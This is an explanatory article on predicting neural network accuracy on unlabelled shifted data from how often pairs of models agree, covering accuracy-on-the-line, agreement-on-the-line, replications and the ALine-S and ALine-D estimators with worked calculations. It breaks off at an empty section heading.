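# Predicting neural network accuracy under distribution shift from agreement between models

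## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels: the background

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which give the correct class of each input. People who train a classifier have labels for the training data and can set some of that data aside for testing. Data from a new source often come without labels, and accuracy on them is usually lower, by an amount that can't be measured directly. Several lines of research try to estimate accuracy on the new source from unlabelled data. One of them, from 2022, uses how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer.

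Suppose three hospitals pool slides of lymph node tissue on which pathologists have marked breast cancer metastases, and train a neural network to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. A fourth hospital wants to use the network. It has plenty of slides, but nobody has marked them, so it can't directly measure the network's accuracy on them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with practical distribution shifts, tested this case using labels from the new hospital. The networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new one. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the networks lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides are probably the main cause.

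Further patches from the three training hospitals come from the same source as the training data, so they are in-distribution (ID) data. A labelled validation set exists for them. The fourth hospital's patches come from a related but different source, so they are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. "Distribution" here means the joint probability of inputs and labels, and a distribution shift is any difference in that probability between training and use. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), labelled OOD data are often very hard to obtain, so people commonly have to make do with unlabelled data, as with the fourth hospital.

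No estimator can handle every shift, because the same unlabelled images are consistent with many different sets of correct labels. Any estimate therefore relies on some assumption about how classifiers behave when the data change. These assumptions do not always hold. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of label-free estimators, found that current ones fail when the groups in the data depend on an attribute that has a strong but spurious correlation with the class.

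### Accuracy, agreement and the fitted line

Write h(x) for the class that a model h assigns to an input x, and y for the correct class. For inputs and labels from a given distribution,

Acc(h) = P[h(x) = y]

Agr(h, h′) = P[h(x) = h′(x)]

Agreement, the second quantity, is the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction. Disagreement is one minus agreement. To estimate agreement, one runs both models on m inputs and divides the number of matches by m. The formula does not include the correct class y, so this can be done without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) set out to exploit this in *Agreement-on-the-Line*.

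Much of the evidence in this field consists of scatter plots in which each point is one model, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Before fitting a straight line, researchers rescale both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. It maps a proportion to the point on the bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Accuracy has a ceiling at 100%, so two accuracies can follow a straight line only over a limited range, and the transform removes that ceiling. It also makes a gain from 98% to 99% about ten times as large on the transformed axes as a gain from 60% to 61%.

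The fitted line is then

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + b

with slope a and intercept b. R² is the share of the variation in the points that the line explains, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

For networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, Baek and colleagues fitted a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. An ID accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645. The line gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.17, and Φ(1.17) is 0.88, so the predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is 88%. The same calculation predicts 69% for a network with 80% ID accuracy. The weaker network therefore loses eleven points and the stronger one seven, although both lie on the same straight line when accuracies are plotted on the probit scale.

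### The datasets

Much of the ID data comes from two long-standing benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The standard version of ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Seven shifted datasets recur in this literature, three of them from the WILDS collection.

- CIFAR-10.1 is a test set of about 2,000 images whose makers repeated the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could.
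- CIFAR-10.2 is a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, by a different team with different annotators.
- CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 test set under 19 artificial corruptions, among them fog, snow and Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity.
- ImageNetV2 is a reproduction of the ImageNet test set.
- fMoW (Functional Map of the World, from WILDS) contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018.
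- iWildCam (from WILDS) contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes of animal. The OOD photographs come from cameras that contributed nothing to the training set.
- Camelyon17 (from WILDS) is the tumour dataset. Its training set has about 302,000 patches from three hospitals, and its OOD test set has about 85,000 patches from another hospital.

### Accuracy-on-the-line

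Classical theory is little help in predicting how far accuracy will fall. It bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the two distributions, so when they are far apart, almost any OOD accuracy satisfies the bound.

Experiments with reproduced test sets gave much more regular results. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% on a new CIFAR-10 test set, although they had carefully tried to match the original. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same researchers, reported drops of 11% to 14% on a new ImageNet test set. Yet the models kept almost exactly the same ranking. Plotted against accuracy on the original test set, accuracy on the new one lay close to a straight line, even without the probit transform. The slope was 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and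 1.1 for ImageNet, so each point gained on the original test set went with a gain of more than a point on the new one.

These were all near-copies of existing benchmarks, though, and nearly all of the models were similar neural networks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the regularity extends. For each pair of ID and OOD datasets, they trained many models on the ID data, measured each model's accuracy on both test sets, and plotted the results on probit axes. In total, they trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, counting intermediate stages of training. The models ranged from modern convolutional networks (the standard architecture for images at the time) to much older methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and random forests.

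On many of the shifts the points fell on a line, and old and new methods shared it.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| fMoW, 2002–2013 | fMoW, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
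| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | iWildCam, new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | iWildCam, new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Miller and colleagues named this regularity accuracy-on-the-line. They found equally tight lines when CIFAR-10 models classified images from two other benchmarks, CINIC-10 and STL-10. They also found a line with an R² of 0.975 for estimating the position and orientation of household objects in rendered scenes, a task that is not classification in the usual sense.

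The iWildCam rows warrant some caution. Miller and colleagues listed this dataset among those with precise trends, but an R² of 0.536 indicates a fairly loose fit. Part of the scatter is probably measurement noise, because they scored models by macro F1, which weights rare species as much as common ones, and many species have ten or fewer test photographs. Baek and colleagues later grouped iWildCam with the shifts that lack a strong linear trend, which seems the safer classification.

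The same line fits models that differ widely in size and training. Miller and colleagues varied the size of their CIFAR-10 models, the learning rate and the strength of regularization (penalties that discourage overfitting). They also tested a network after each of its 350 passes through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. These changes moved models far along the line but not off it, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment on CIFAR-10.2. Experiments on fMoW gave the same result.

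Pretraining on other data has less consistent effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 or fMoW stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but at higher accuracy. On iWildCam, they followed a separate line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10 also followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and new test sets. This would make sense if part of the usual drop comes from fitting peculiarities of the ID data, since these networks never trained on that data. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, was slightly above the usual line on CIFAR-10.2 without further training.

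Miller and colleagues therefore restricted their conjecture to models trained on ID data in the ordinary way, by minimising average error. They proposed that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a probit line gives the OOD accuracy of any such model to within one percentage point. They also proved that linear classifiers fall close to such a line in a simple Gaussian model of the data. But the line is an empirical fact about the models people actually train, and no general law requires every model to fall on it. Miller and colleagues showed this with an artificial counterexample, in which a good classifier's answer is replaced with a random class on a random fraction of inputs. As that fraction grows, both accuracies fall towards chance along a straight path on ordinary axes, and the probit transform bends this path away from the line.

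### Where no line appeared

The pattern failed under some shifts even for ordinary models, most clearly on Camelyon17. Among networks with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to about 95%, and R² was 0.40. Randomness in training did not explain the spread, since R² was still 0.39 when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model.

Several CIFAR-10-C corruptions also failed to show a clear linear trend, especially Gaussian noise, with an R² of 0.44. A third exception was an earlier version of iWildCam. Its OOD test set came from new cameras, as in the later version, but its ID test set included photographs from the same bursts as training photographs, often of the same animal in the same spot. Pretrained networks all scored well on that ID test set, but their OOD accuracies varied widely, so the points formed a nearly vertical band. The linear trend can evidently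 disappear because of how ID accuracy is measured, without any change to the new data.

A user could not have told the two groups apart from the descriptions of these datasets. Fog and Gaussian noise are both artificial corruptions of the same photographs, and satellite images from later years are not obviously more benign than slides from another hospital. Miller and colleagues had no theory that fully separated the two groups.

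### Why the accuracy line does not by itself predict accuracy

The 2021 result helped researchers choose between models without OOD labels, because where a line with positive slope exists, the model with the best ID accuracy is also likely to have the best OOD accuracy. The line also gave them a baseline for testing claims of robustness. If a training method adds robustness, its models should lie above the line.

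The fourth hospital wants to know the network's OOD accuracy on its own slides. It knows the network's ID accuracy, but to convert that into an OOD accuracy it needs the slope and intercept of the line for its slides. The slope and intercept vary from shift to shift. For example, an ID accuracy of 95% corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 88% on the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1, but 83% on their line for the snow corruption in CIFAR-10-C. To find the right line, the hospital would have to measure the OOD accuracy of several models, which requires OOD labels. If it had enough labels to do that, it could measure the network's accuracy directly.

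Checking whether a line exists at all also requires labels if accuracies are the only evidence. If the new hospital's slides behave like Camelyon17, a network with 95% ID accuracy could be nearly perfect or useless on them. Baek and colleagues saw this need for labels as a gap in the earlier work.

The hospital can measure agreement by running two networks on its unlabeled slides and counting how often their predictions match. When two networks differ on a patch, at least one is wrong, so if they differ on 30% of patches, their average accuracy is at most 85%. High agreement is harder to interpret. Earlier work had found that disagreement between networks trained from different random starting points tracks their error on ID data, but an unfamiliar stain could mislead two networks in the same way, so that they agree and are both wrong. The question is whether agreement can still substitute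 for accuracy closely enough that a line fitted to agreement has the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line, which the hospital cannot fit without labels.

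## Measurements across hundreds of trained networks

Baek and colleagues chose more than 20 shifts for which OOD labels exist. For each shift, they fitted one line to the accuracies of many networks and another to the agreements between them, then checked whether the two lines matched. Most of the networks came from a collection assembled by Miller and colleagues: 467 trained on CIFAR-10, 161 on fMoW, 157 on iWildCam and 269 on Camelyon17. For ImageNetV2, they used about 50 publicly available ImageNet networks. They also trained 36 networks for RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of cell images in which the shift comes from differences between experimental batches. The architectures ranged from older convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and VGG, to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

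Each point in the agreement plots represents a pair of networks, with the pair's agreement on ID data on the horizontal axis and its agreement on OOD data on the vertical axis. The 467 CIFAR-10 networks form 108,811 pairs, so Baek and colleagues plotted only as many randomly chosen pairs as there were networks. They applied the probit transform to both accuracies and agreements.

### Three properties

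They called the pattern they found agreement-on-the-line and described it by three properties:

- When accuracy follows a line closely (R² of 0.95 or more), agreement also follows a line closely.
- When both follow a line closely, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When accuracy follows a line only loosely (R² of 0.75 or less), so does agreement.

The fourth hospital relies on all of this. If the agreements between its networks follow a tight line, it concludes that the accuracies do too, and it takes the slope and intercept from the agreement line. If the agreements scatter, it does not rely on the line. But if the agreements followed a tight line on some shift while the accuracies scattered, the hospital would get a precise-looking estimate and no warning that it was wrong.

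Baek and colleagues reported these fits for eight shifts. The last column gives a 95% interval for the accuracy slope minus the agreement slope.

| Shift | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Accuracy intercept | Agreement intercept | Accuracy R² | Agreement R² | Slope difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 | −0.046 to 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 | −0.120 to −0.030 |
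| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 | −0.072 to 0.061 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 | −0.077 to 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 | −0.067 to 0.047 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 | −0.042 to 0.030 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 | not tested |
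| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 | not tested |

On the first six shifts, the agreement lines fit about as tightly as the accuracy lines. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement follows its line closely. The two Camelyon17 lines happen to have similar slopes and intercepts, but each explains only about a quarter of the variation, so the match does little to help predict a single network's accuracy. On iWildCam, the slopes also differ widely.

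Part of the scatter on iWildCam may come from mixing pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. The two groups followed separate lines in Miller and colleagues' experiments, but Baek and colleagues plotted them together because they judged the trends to be the same on all eight shifts.

Baek and colleagues chose the cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.75 only to sort these eight shifts into strong and weak, and none of the eight has an accuracy R² between 0.738 and 0.974. Over a wider set of shifts, which included CINIC-10, STL-10 and the other CIFAR-10-C corruptions, they described a gradient in which the slopes and intercepts of the two lines matched more closely as R² rose. A user who finds an agreement R² of 0.85 can therefore expect a rougher match than at 0.99, but can't tell from the cut-offs whether the match is close enough.

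The accuracy and agreement lines also tightened together in an experiment with artificial noise. Miller and colleagues had added two kinds of Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. One kind varied independently from pixel to pixel, and the other had the same covariance as the images, so neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs. The researchers' Gaussian model of the data predicted a tighter accuracy line for the matched noise, and their experiment confirmed this. Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison with agreement and found that the agreement line was also tighter for the matched noise.

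### How close the two lines are

For a network with 80% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives an OOD accuracy of 68.9% on CIFAR-10.1, and the agreement line gives 69.7%. At the same ID accuracy, the two lines differ by at most one percentage point for fog and snow, two points for ImageNetV2, and more than four for CIFAR-10.2 (64.0% against 68.4%). On fMoW, at 60% ID accuracy, they differ by nearly two points, almost entirely because of their intercepts, since the slopes are 0.952 and 0.954.

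The agreement line gives the higher figure in all six cases. This suggests that agreement tends to make networks look slightly more accurate than they are, although the six results are not independent, because four of the shifts share the same 467 networks.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the two slopes differ. For each of the six shifts, they drew 1,000 random subsets of 10 models, fitted both lines to each subset, and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope. The table gives the 95% interval of those 1,000 differences. The slopes count as different if the interval excludes zero, which happened only for CIFAR-10.2.

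The other five results do not establish that the slopes are equal. Lines fitted to ten models are imprecise, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The interval for fog contains both zero and −0.077. With the intercept held fixed, an agreement slope steeper by 0.077 would raise the prediction for a network with 95% ID accuracy from 87% to 90%. Larger subsets would probably have given narrower intervals and might have exposed more differences, especially as the agreement slope is steeper on all six shifts. Showing that two slopes are equal for practical purposes requires setting a tolerance in advance and checking that the whole interval falls within it. Baek and colleagues did not do this, nor did they test the intercepts.

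Still, the match is too close to be a coincidence. The accuracy slope ranges from 0.762 to 0.952 across the six shifts, and the agreement slope is within 0.04 of it on five of them. The evidence supports the claim that the two lines are nearly the same, with an error of about one or two points in most cases and four in the worst.

### Which pairs of networks lie on the line

The match between the two lines would be uninteresting if agreement equalled accuracy for every pair of networks on both ID and OOD data, because the agreement points would then land on top of the accuracy points. Yu and colleagues recount that networks differing only in their random starting points or the order of the training examples agree on ID data about as often as they are correct.

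Baek and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy for 468 random pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. For most pairs, agreement differed from the pair's average accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so it does not directly estimate accuracy. The agreements and accuracies still lie on the same line, at different points, so the same slope and intercept describe how both fall on CIFAR-10.1. For example, if two networks are each 80% accurate on CIFAR-10 and agree on 85% of its images, the fitted lines predict that each will be 69% accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and that they will agree on 75% of its images.

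A model's agreement with a perfect classifier is its accuracy, so high accuracy alone would make agreement and accuracy similar among very good networks. Weak networks are therefore a better test. Baek and colleagues coloured the points in their agreement plots by each pair's average ID accuracy and found that pairs of poor networks followed the line as well as pairs of good ones.

Pairs with different architectures also lay on the line, as did pairs of checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different stages of its training. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and saved its predictions after every fifth pass. They did the same with a larger network on ImageNet, saving after every pass. In both cases, the line for agreement between checkpoints matched the accuracy line in slope and intercept, even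 though each checkpoint develops from the one before, which could have made them too similar. This is useful in practice because few users have hundreds of independently trained networks.

One experiment used reading comprehension instead of classification. In this task, a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage, and the F1 score measures how far those words overlap with a reference answer. Baek and colleagues took 99 models trained on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and tested them on Amazon product reviews. To measure agreement between two models, they scored each model's answers against the other's and averaged the two scores. This F1 agreement followed a line with an R² of 0.94. The result comes from a single text dataset, but it suggests that the relation is not confined to images or to exact matches between class labels.

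### Other kinds of model

Accuracy-on-the-line holds for old and new methods together, so one might expect agreement-on-the-line to do the same. Baek and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C fog with six other families of model:

- linear models, such as logistic regression, which add up weighted inputs
- support vector machines with kernels, which separate classes by measuring how similar an input is to the training examples
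- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples
- random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees
- AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one
- random-features models, which train a simple classifier on features fixed in advance

The accuracies of all these models and of the neural networks fell on one line. Baek and colleagues measured agreement between models of the same family. On several shifts, the agreement points for several families fell on a separate line for each family, but with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. Results on CIFAR-10.2 and fMoW were broadly the same, though on CIFAR-10.2 the agreement line for random-features models had a slope close to that of the accuracy line.

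A tight agreement line is therefore not enough to predict accuracy. A user who fitted a line to agreements between random forests might get a high R² and still have the wrong slope and intercept for the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues concluded that something about neural networks makes the two lines coincide, but did not identify it. Depth alone can't explain this, because linear models also show the relation when their inputs are CLIP features instead of pixels.

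The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the random forests fall on the same accuracy line as the neural networks on fog. A user could in principle estimate the slope and intercept from agreement between neural networks, then apply them to a random forest's ID accuracy to predict its OOD accuracy.

### Measurements by other groups

All of the measurements so far come from one research group, and Baek and colleagues did not claim that the relation is universal. Two later papers, *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), extend the relation to other settings, but they share authors with the original paper, so they are not independent checks.

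Two papers by other groups do test it. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied subpopulation shifts, in which the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. In a typical case, a majority group made up 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%, while the OOD test set contained equal numbers of both. A model that is 95% accurate on the majority and 50% on the minority would have 90.5% ID accuracy and 72.5% OOD accuracy.

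The best independent support for the relation comes from the three of the six datasets that had a rare group but no misleading cue. On these, accuracy was linear after the probit transform, and the agreement results matched the accuracy results almost perfectly.

The other three datasets contained a spurious correlation, a link between the class and some irrelevant feature that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, most cats might appear indoors and most dogs outdoors. The accuracies on these datasets followed a curve even on probit axes. The agreements followed a separate curve above it, so an estimate based on agreement would be too high. Liang and colleagues suggest that models pick up the same spurious feature and therefore make the same mistakes. Two networks that judge by the background will both call an outdoor cat a dog, so they agree even though both are wrong.

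The error is in the same direction as the small gaps that Baek and colleagues measured on their six strong shifts, but much more serious. The two studies are hard to compare numerically because Liang and colleagues smoothed their accuracy and agreement points into curves and compared these by eye, and their main text gives no slopes or R² for agreement. Agreement also curved on the three datasets with a spurious correlation, so a user might notice that something was wrong, but without an R² it is unclear how visible the curvature would be.

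In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) combined a mathematical analysis with experiments on CIFAR-10-C, Tiny ImageNet-C (a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet) and Camelyon17. They used two-layer networks and trained only the second layer, leaving the first at its random initial weights. They trained each network on 1,000 images to output a number for one of two classes, and varied the width of the first layer from 3,000 to 49,000 units. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between the outputs of two networks with the same training images but different random weights.

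On all three datasets, OOD disagreement was a linear function of ID disagreement, but prediction error showed no clear linear trend, especially on Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17. This conflicts with the claim that when accuracy is only loosely linear, agreement is too. The Camelyon17 result also contrasts directly with that of Baek and colleagues, who found an agreement R² of only 0.226 on that dataset.

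The two Camelyon17 experiments differ in many ways, though. Baek and colleagues compared 269 classifiers with ten kinds of architecture, whereas Lee and colleagues varied only the width of one simple model, trained it on one hospital and tested it on another. Lee and colleagues' networks also resemble the random-features models for which Baek and colleagues had already found that the two lines usually do not match. So Lee and colleagues' experiment is not a counterexample for ordinary neural networks.

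Lee and colleagues' explanation is more worrying than the experiment because it does not depend on the kind of model. The relation between an image and its correct label may change from one hospital to another. Such a change affects the models' error but not their disagreement, which is computed without labels. If this happened at the fourth hospital, the agreements could lie on a line while the accuracies did not.

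Label-free methods also exist for object detection, in which a model draws boxes around the objects in an image. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) measures how stable one detector's boxes remain when some of its internal features are switched off, then uses labelled sample sets to learn how this stability relates to the detector's precision. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well one detector's boxes overlap across altered versions of the same image. Neither method compares the predictions of different detectors or fits ID and OOD lines, so neither tests agreement-on-the-line.

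A search of the preprint server arXiv for independent replications from 2023 to 2026 found only the studies by Liang and Lee and their colleagues. The search covered general image classification, chest X-rays, graphs, object detection, language models and benchmarks of label-free estimators. It did not include PubMed or the wider web, so it could have missed a replication in a medical journal. A hospital that wants to rely on the method would benefit most from a test on medical images.

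## How the agreement line is turned into an accuracy estimate

To estimate its network's accuracy on its own slides, the fourth hospital needs several neural networks trained on the same ID data, a labelled ID validation set, and unlabelled OOD images. Baek and colleagues proposed two methods, ALine-S and ALine-D. ALine-S (S for "simple") puts a network's ID accuracy into the equation of the agreement line and uses the result as the estimate of its OOD accuracy. ALine-D uses the same line but adjusts each network's estimate according to how often it agrees with the others on the OOD images.

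### ALine-S

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run every network on the ID validation images and on the OOD images, and save the predicted classes.
2. Compute each network's ID accuracy from the validation labels. No other step uses labels.
3. For every pair of networks, compute the agreement on the ID images and the agreement on the OOD images. A collection of n networks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 networks give 105.
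4. Apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies and agreements.
5. Fit a line to the pairs by least squares. The fitted slope â and intercept b̂ are the values of a and b that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

   [Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(hᵢ, hⱼ)) − a · Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(hᵢ, hⱼ)) − b]²

6. Compute the R² of this line. If it is low, stop, because the accuracies probably don't follow a line either.
7. Put each network's ID accuracy into the line and undo the transform:

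   estimated Acc_OOD(h) = Φ(â · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + b̂)

Once the networks are trained, the estimate takes little computation. Each network processes each set of images once, and the remaining steps are counting matching predictions and fitting a line.

Baek and colleagues gave no cut-off for step 6. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* excludes shifts with an agreement R² of 0.95 or less from its main results, and that threshold is a reasonable starting point.

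Anyone implementing the method should take the formula in step 7 from the original paper. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models* and *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* both print it without the probit transform on the ID accuracy. This is presumably a slip, since the estimation errors they report are far too small to have come from the printed formula. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the formula in the test-time adaptation paper would give an estimate of 73% on the CIFAR-10.1 agreement line, when the correct estimate is about 89%.

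### Two worked estimates

Suppose a network has 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 1.645 on the probit scale. The table applies step 7 to the agreement lines that Baek and colleagues published for two reproduced test sets, and shows the result from the accuracy line for comparison.

| New data | Line | Calculation | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Agreement | Φ(0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205) = Φ(1.205) | 88.6% |
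| CIFAR-10.1 | Accuracy | Φ(0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216) = Φ(1.169) | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Agreement | Φ(0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226) = Φ(1.154) | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Accuracy | Φ(0.768 × 1.645 − 0.287) = Φ(0.976) | 83.6% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the estimate is less than a percentage point too high. On CIFAR-10.2, it is four percentage points too high, although the two lines differ by only 0.07 in slope and 0.06 in intercept. The difference in slope accounts for more of the error because the calculation multiplies it by 1.645.

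The accuracy line implies that the network gets 16.4% of CIFAR-10.2 images wrong, while the agreement line implies 12.4%, so the estimate understates the error rate by four points, or about a quarter. The R² check would not detect this problem, because the agreement line for CIFAR-10.2 has an R² of 0.996 even though it is far from the accuracy line.

### ALine-D

ALine-S uses a network's OOD predictions only to fit the line. Two networks with the same ID accuracy therefore get the same estimate, even if one of them agrees with the rest of the collection much less often on the new data. ALine-D takes these differences in agreement into account.

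Suppose accuracies and agreements follow the same line. Averaging the line's equation over two networks gives their average OOD accuracy on the probit scale:

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(hᵢ)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(hⱼ))] = a · ½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(hᵢ)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(hⱼ))] + b

The same line links the pair's two agreements, so b = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(hᵢ, hⱼ)) − a · Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(hᵢ, hⱼ)). Substituting this for b gives

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(hᵢ)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(hⱼ))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(hᵢ, hⱼ)) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(hᵢ)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(hⱼ))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(hᵢ, hⱼ))}

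The right-hand side is the pair's OOD agreement plus an adjustment for the difference between agreement and accuracy on ID data. The user can compute all of it by substituting the fitted slope â for a. Baek and colleagues tested the adjustment on every pair of their 467 CIFAR-10 networks. The adjusted agreements were close to the pairs' average OOD accuracies, however large the gap had been before.

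Each pair of networks gives one equation with two unknowns, the OOD accuracies of the two networks. ALine-D needs at least three networks because two form only one pair, and one equation can't determine both accuracies. Three networks form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns and so a unique solution. With more than three, there are more equations than unknowns, so ALine-D takes the least-squares solution, the set of accuracies that comes closest to satisfying them all.

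### What ALine-D adds to ALine-S

Baek and colleagues solved this system of equations by computer. It also has a simple solution that can be derived by hand and shows how the two estimators differ, though they did not print it.

Let sᵢ be the ALine-S estimate for network i and wᵢ the ALine-D estimate, both on the probit scale. Let rᵢⱼ be the deviation of a pair's OOD agreement from the fitted line, positive if the two networks agree more often than the line predicts. In this notation, the equation for each pair becomes

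½(wᵢ + wⱼ) = ½(sᵢ + sⱼ) + rᵢⱼ

ALine-D therefore looks for corrections dᵢ = wᵢ − sᵢ such that the average correction of each pair is as close as possible to that pair's deviation. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to dᵢ to zero gives

(n − 2) · dᵢ + D = 2Rᵢ

where D is the sum of all n corrections and Rᵢ is the sum of the deviations of the n − 1 pairs that include network i. Adding up these equations for all n networks gives (2n − 2) · D on the left and four times the sum of all deviations on the right. Deviations from a least-squares line with an intercept always sum to zero, so D is zero and

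dᵢ = 2/(n − 2) · Rᵢ

If every pair lies exactly on the line, the two estimators give the same result. Otherwise, ALine-D raises the estimate for a network that agrees with the others on the new data more often than the line predicts, and lowers it for one that agrees less often. In a large collection of networks, the correction is about twice the network's average deviation from the line.

In an invented example, networks A, B and C have ID accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94%, and the least-squares line through their agreements has a slope of 0.85, an intercept of −0.20 and an R² of 0.96.

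| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | ID probit | OOD probit | OOD probit on the line | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90.3% | 82.0% | 1.30 | 0.915 | 0.905 | +0.01 |
| A and C | 91.9% | 83.4% | 1.40 | 0.970 | 0.990 | −0.02 |
| B and C | 93.3% | 86.1% | 1.50 | 1.085 | 1.075 | +0.01 |

With three networks, the factor 2/(n − 2) equals 2. The deviations of B's two pairs add up to 0.02, so B's correction is 0.04. For A and for C, the deviations add up to −0.01, so each gets a correction of −0.02.

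| Network | ID accuracy | ALine-S | Correction (probit) | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.3% | −0.02 | 80.8% |
| B | 92% | 84.0% | +0.04 | 85.0% |
| C | 94% | 86.9% | −0.02 | 86.5% |

The corrections always sum to zero, so ALine-D changes individual networks' estimates but not their average on the probit scale. It therefore can't correct the shared error that arises when the whole agreement line lies above the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues' results fit this. On CIFAR-10.2, where the points lie close to their lines but the lines differ, both estimators had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.93 percentage points. On CIFAR-10-C snow, where the lines nearly match but the points scatter more, ALine-D reduced the error from 1.97 to 1.32 points.

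The correction in ALine-D also raises the accuracy estimate for a network that agrees with the others unusually often, even if they agree because they make the same mistakes. ALine-D was at least as accurate as ALine-S on all ten shifts for which Baek and colleagues reported errors, but the advantage did not carry over to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to a task. In the main comparison in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models*, ALine-S had the lower error on 12 of 16 datasets or groups of datasets. On fMoW, its mean absolute percentage error was 7.29%, about half of ALine-D's 14.26%. Shared mistakes are one possible reason, since all the image classifiers in that comparison used features from CLIP. A cautious user would compute both estimates and treat a large difference as a reason to label some images.

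### How many networks, and how many images

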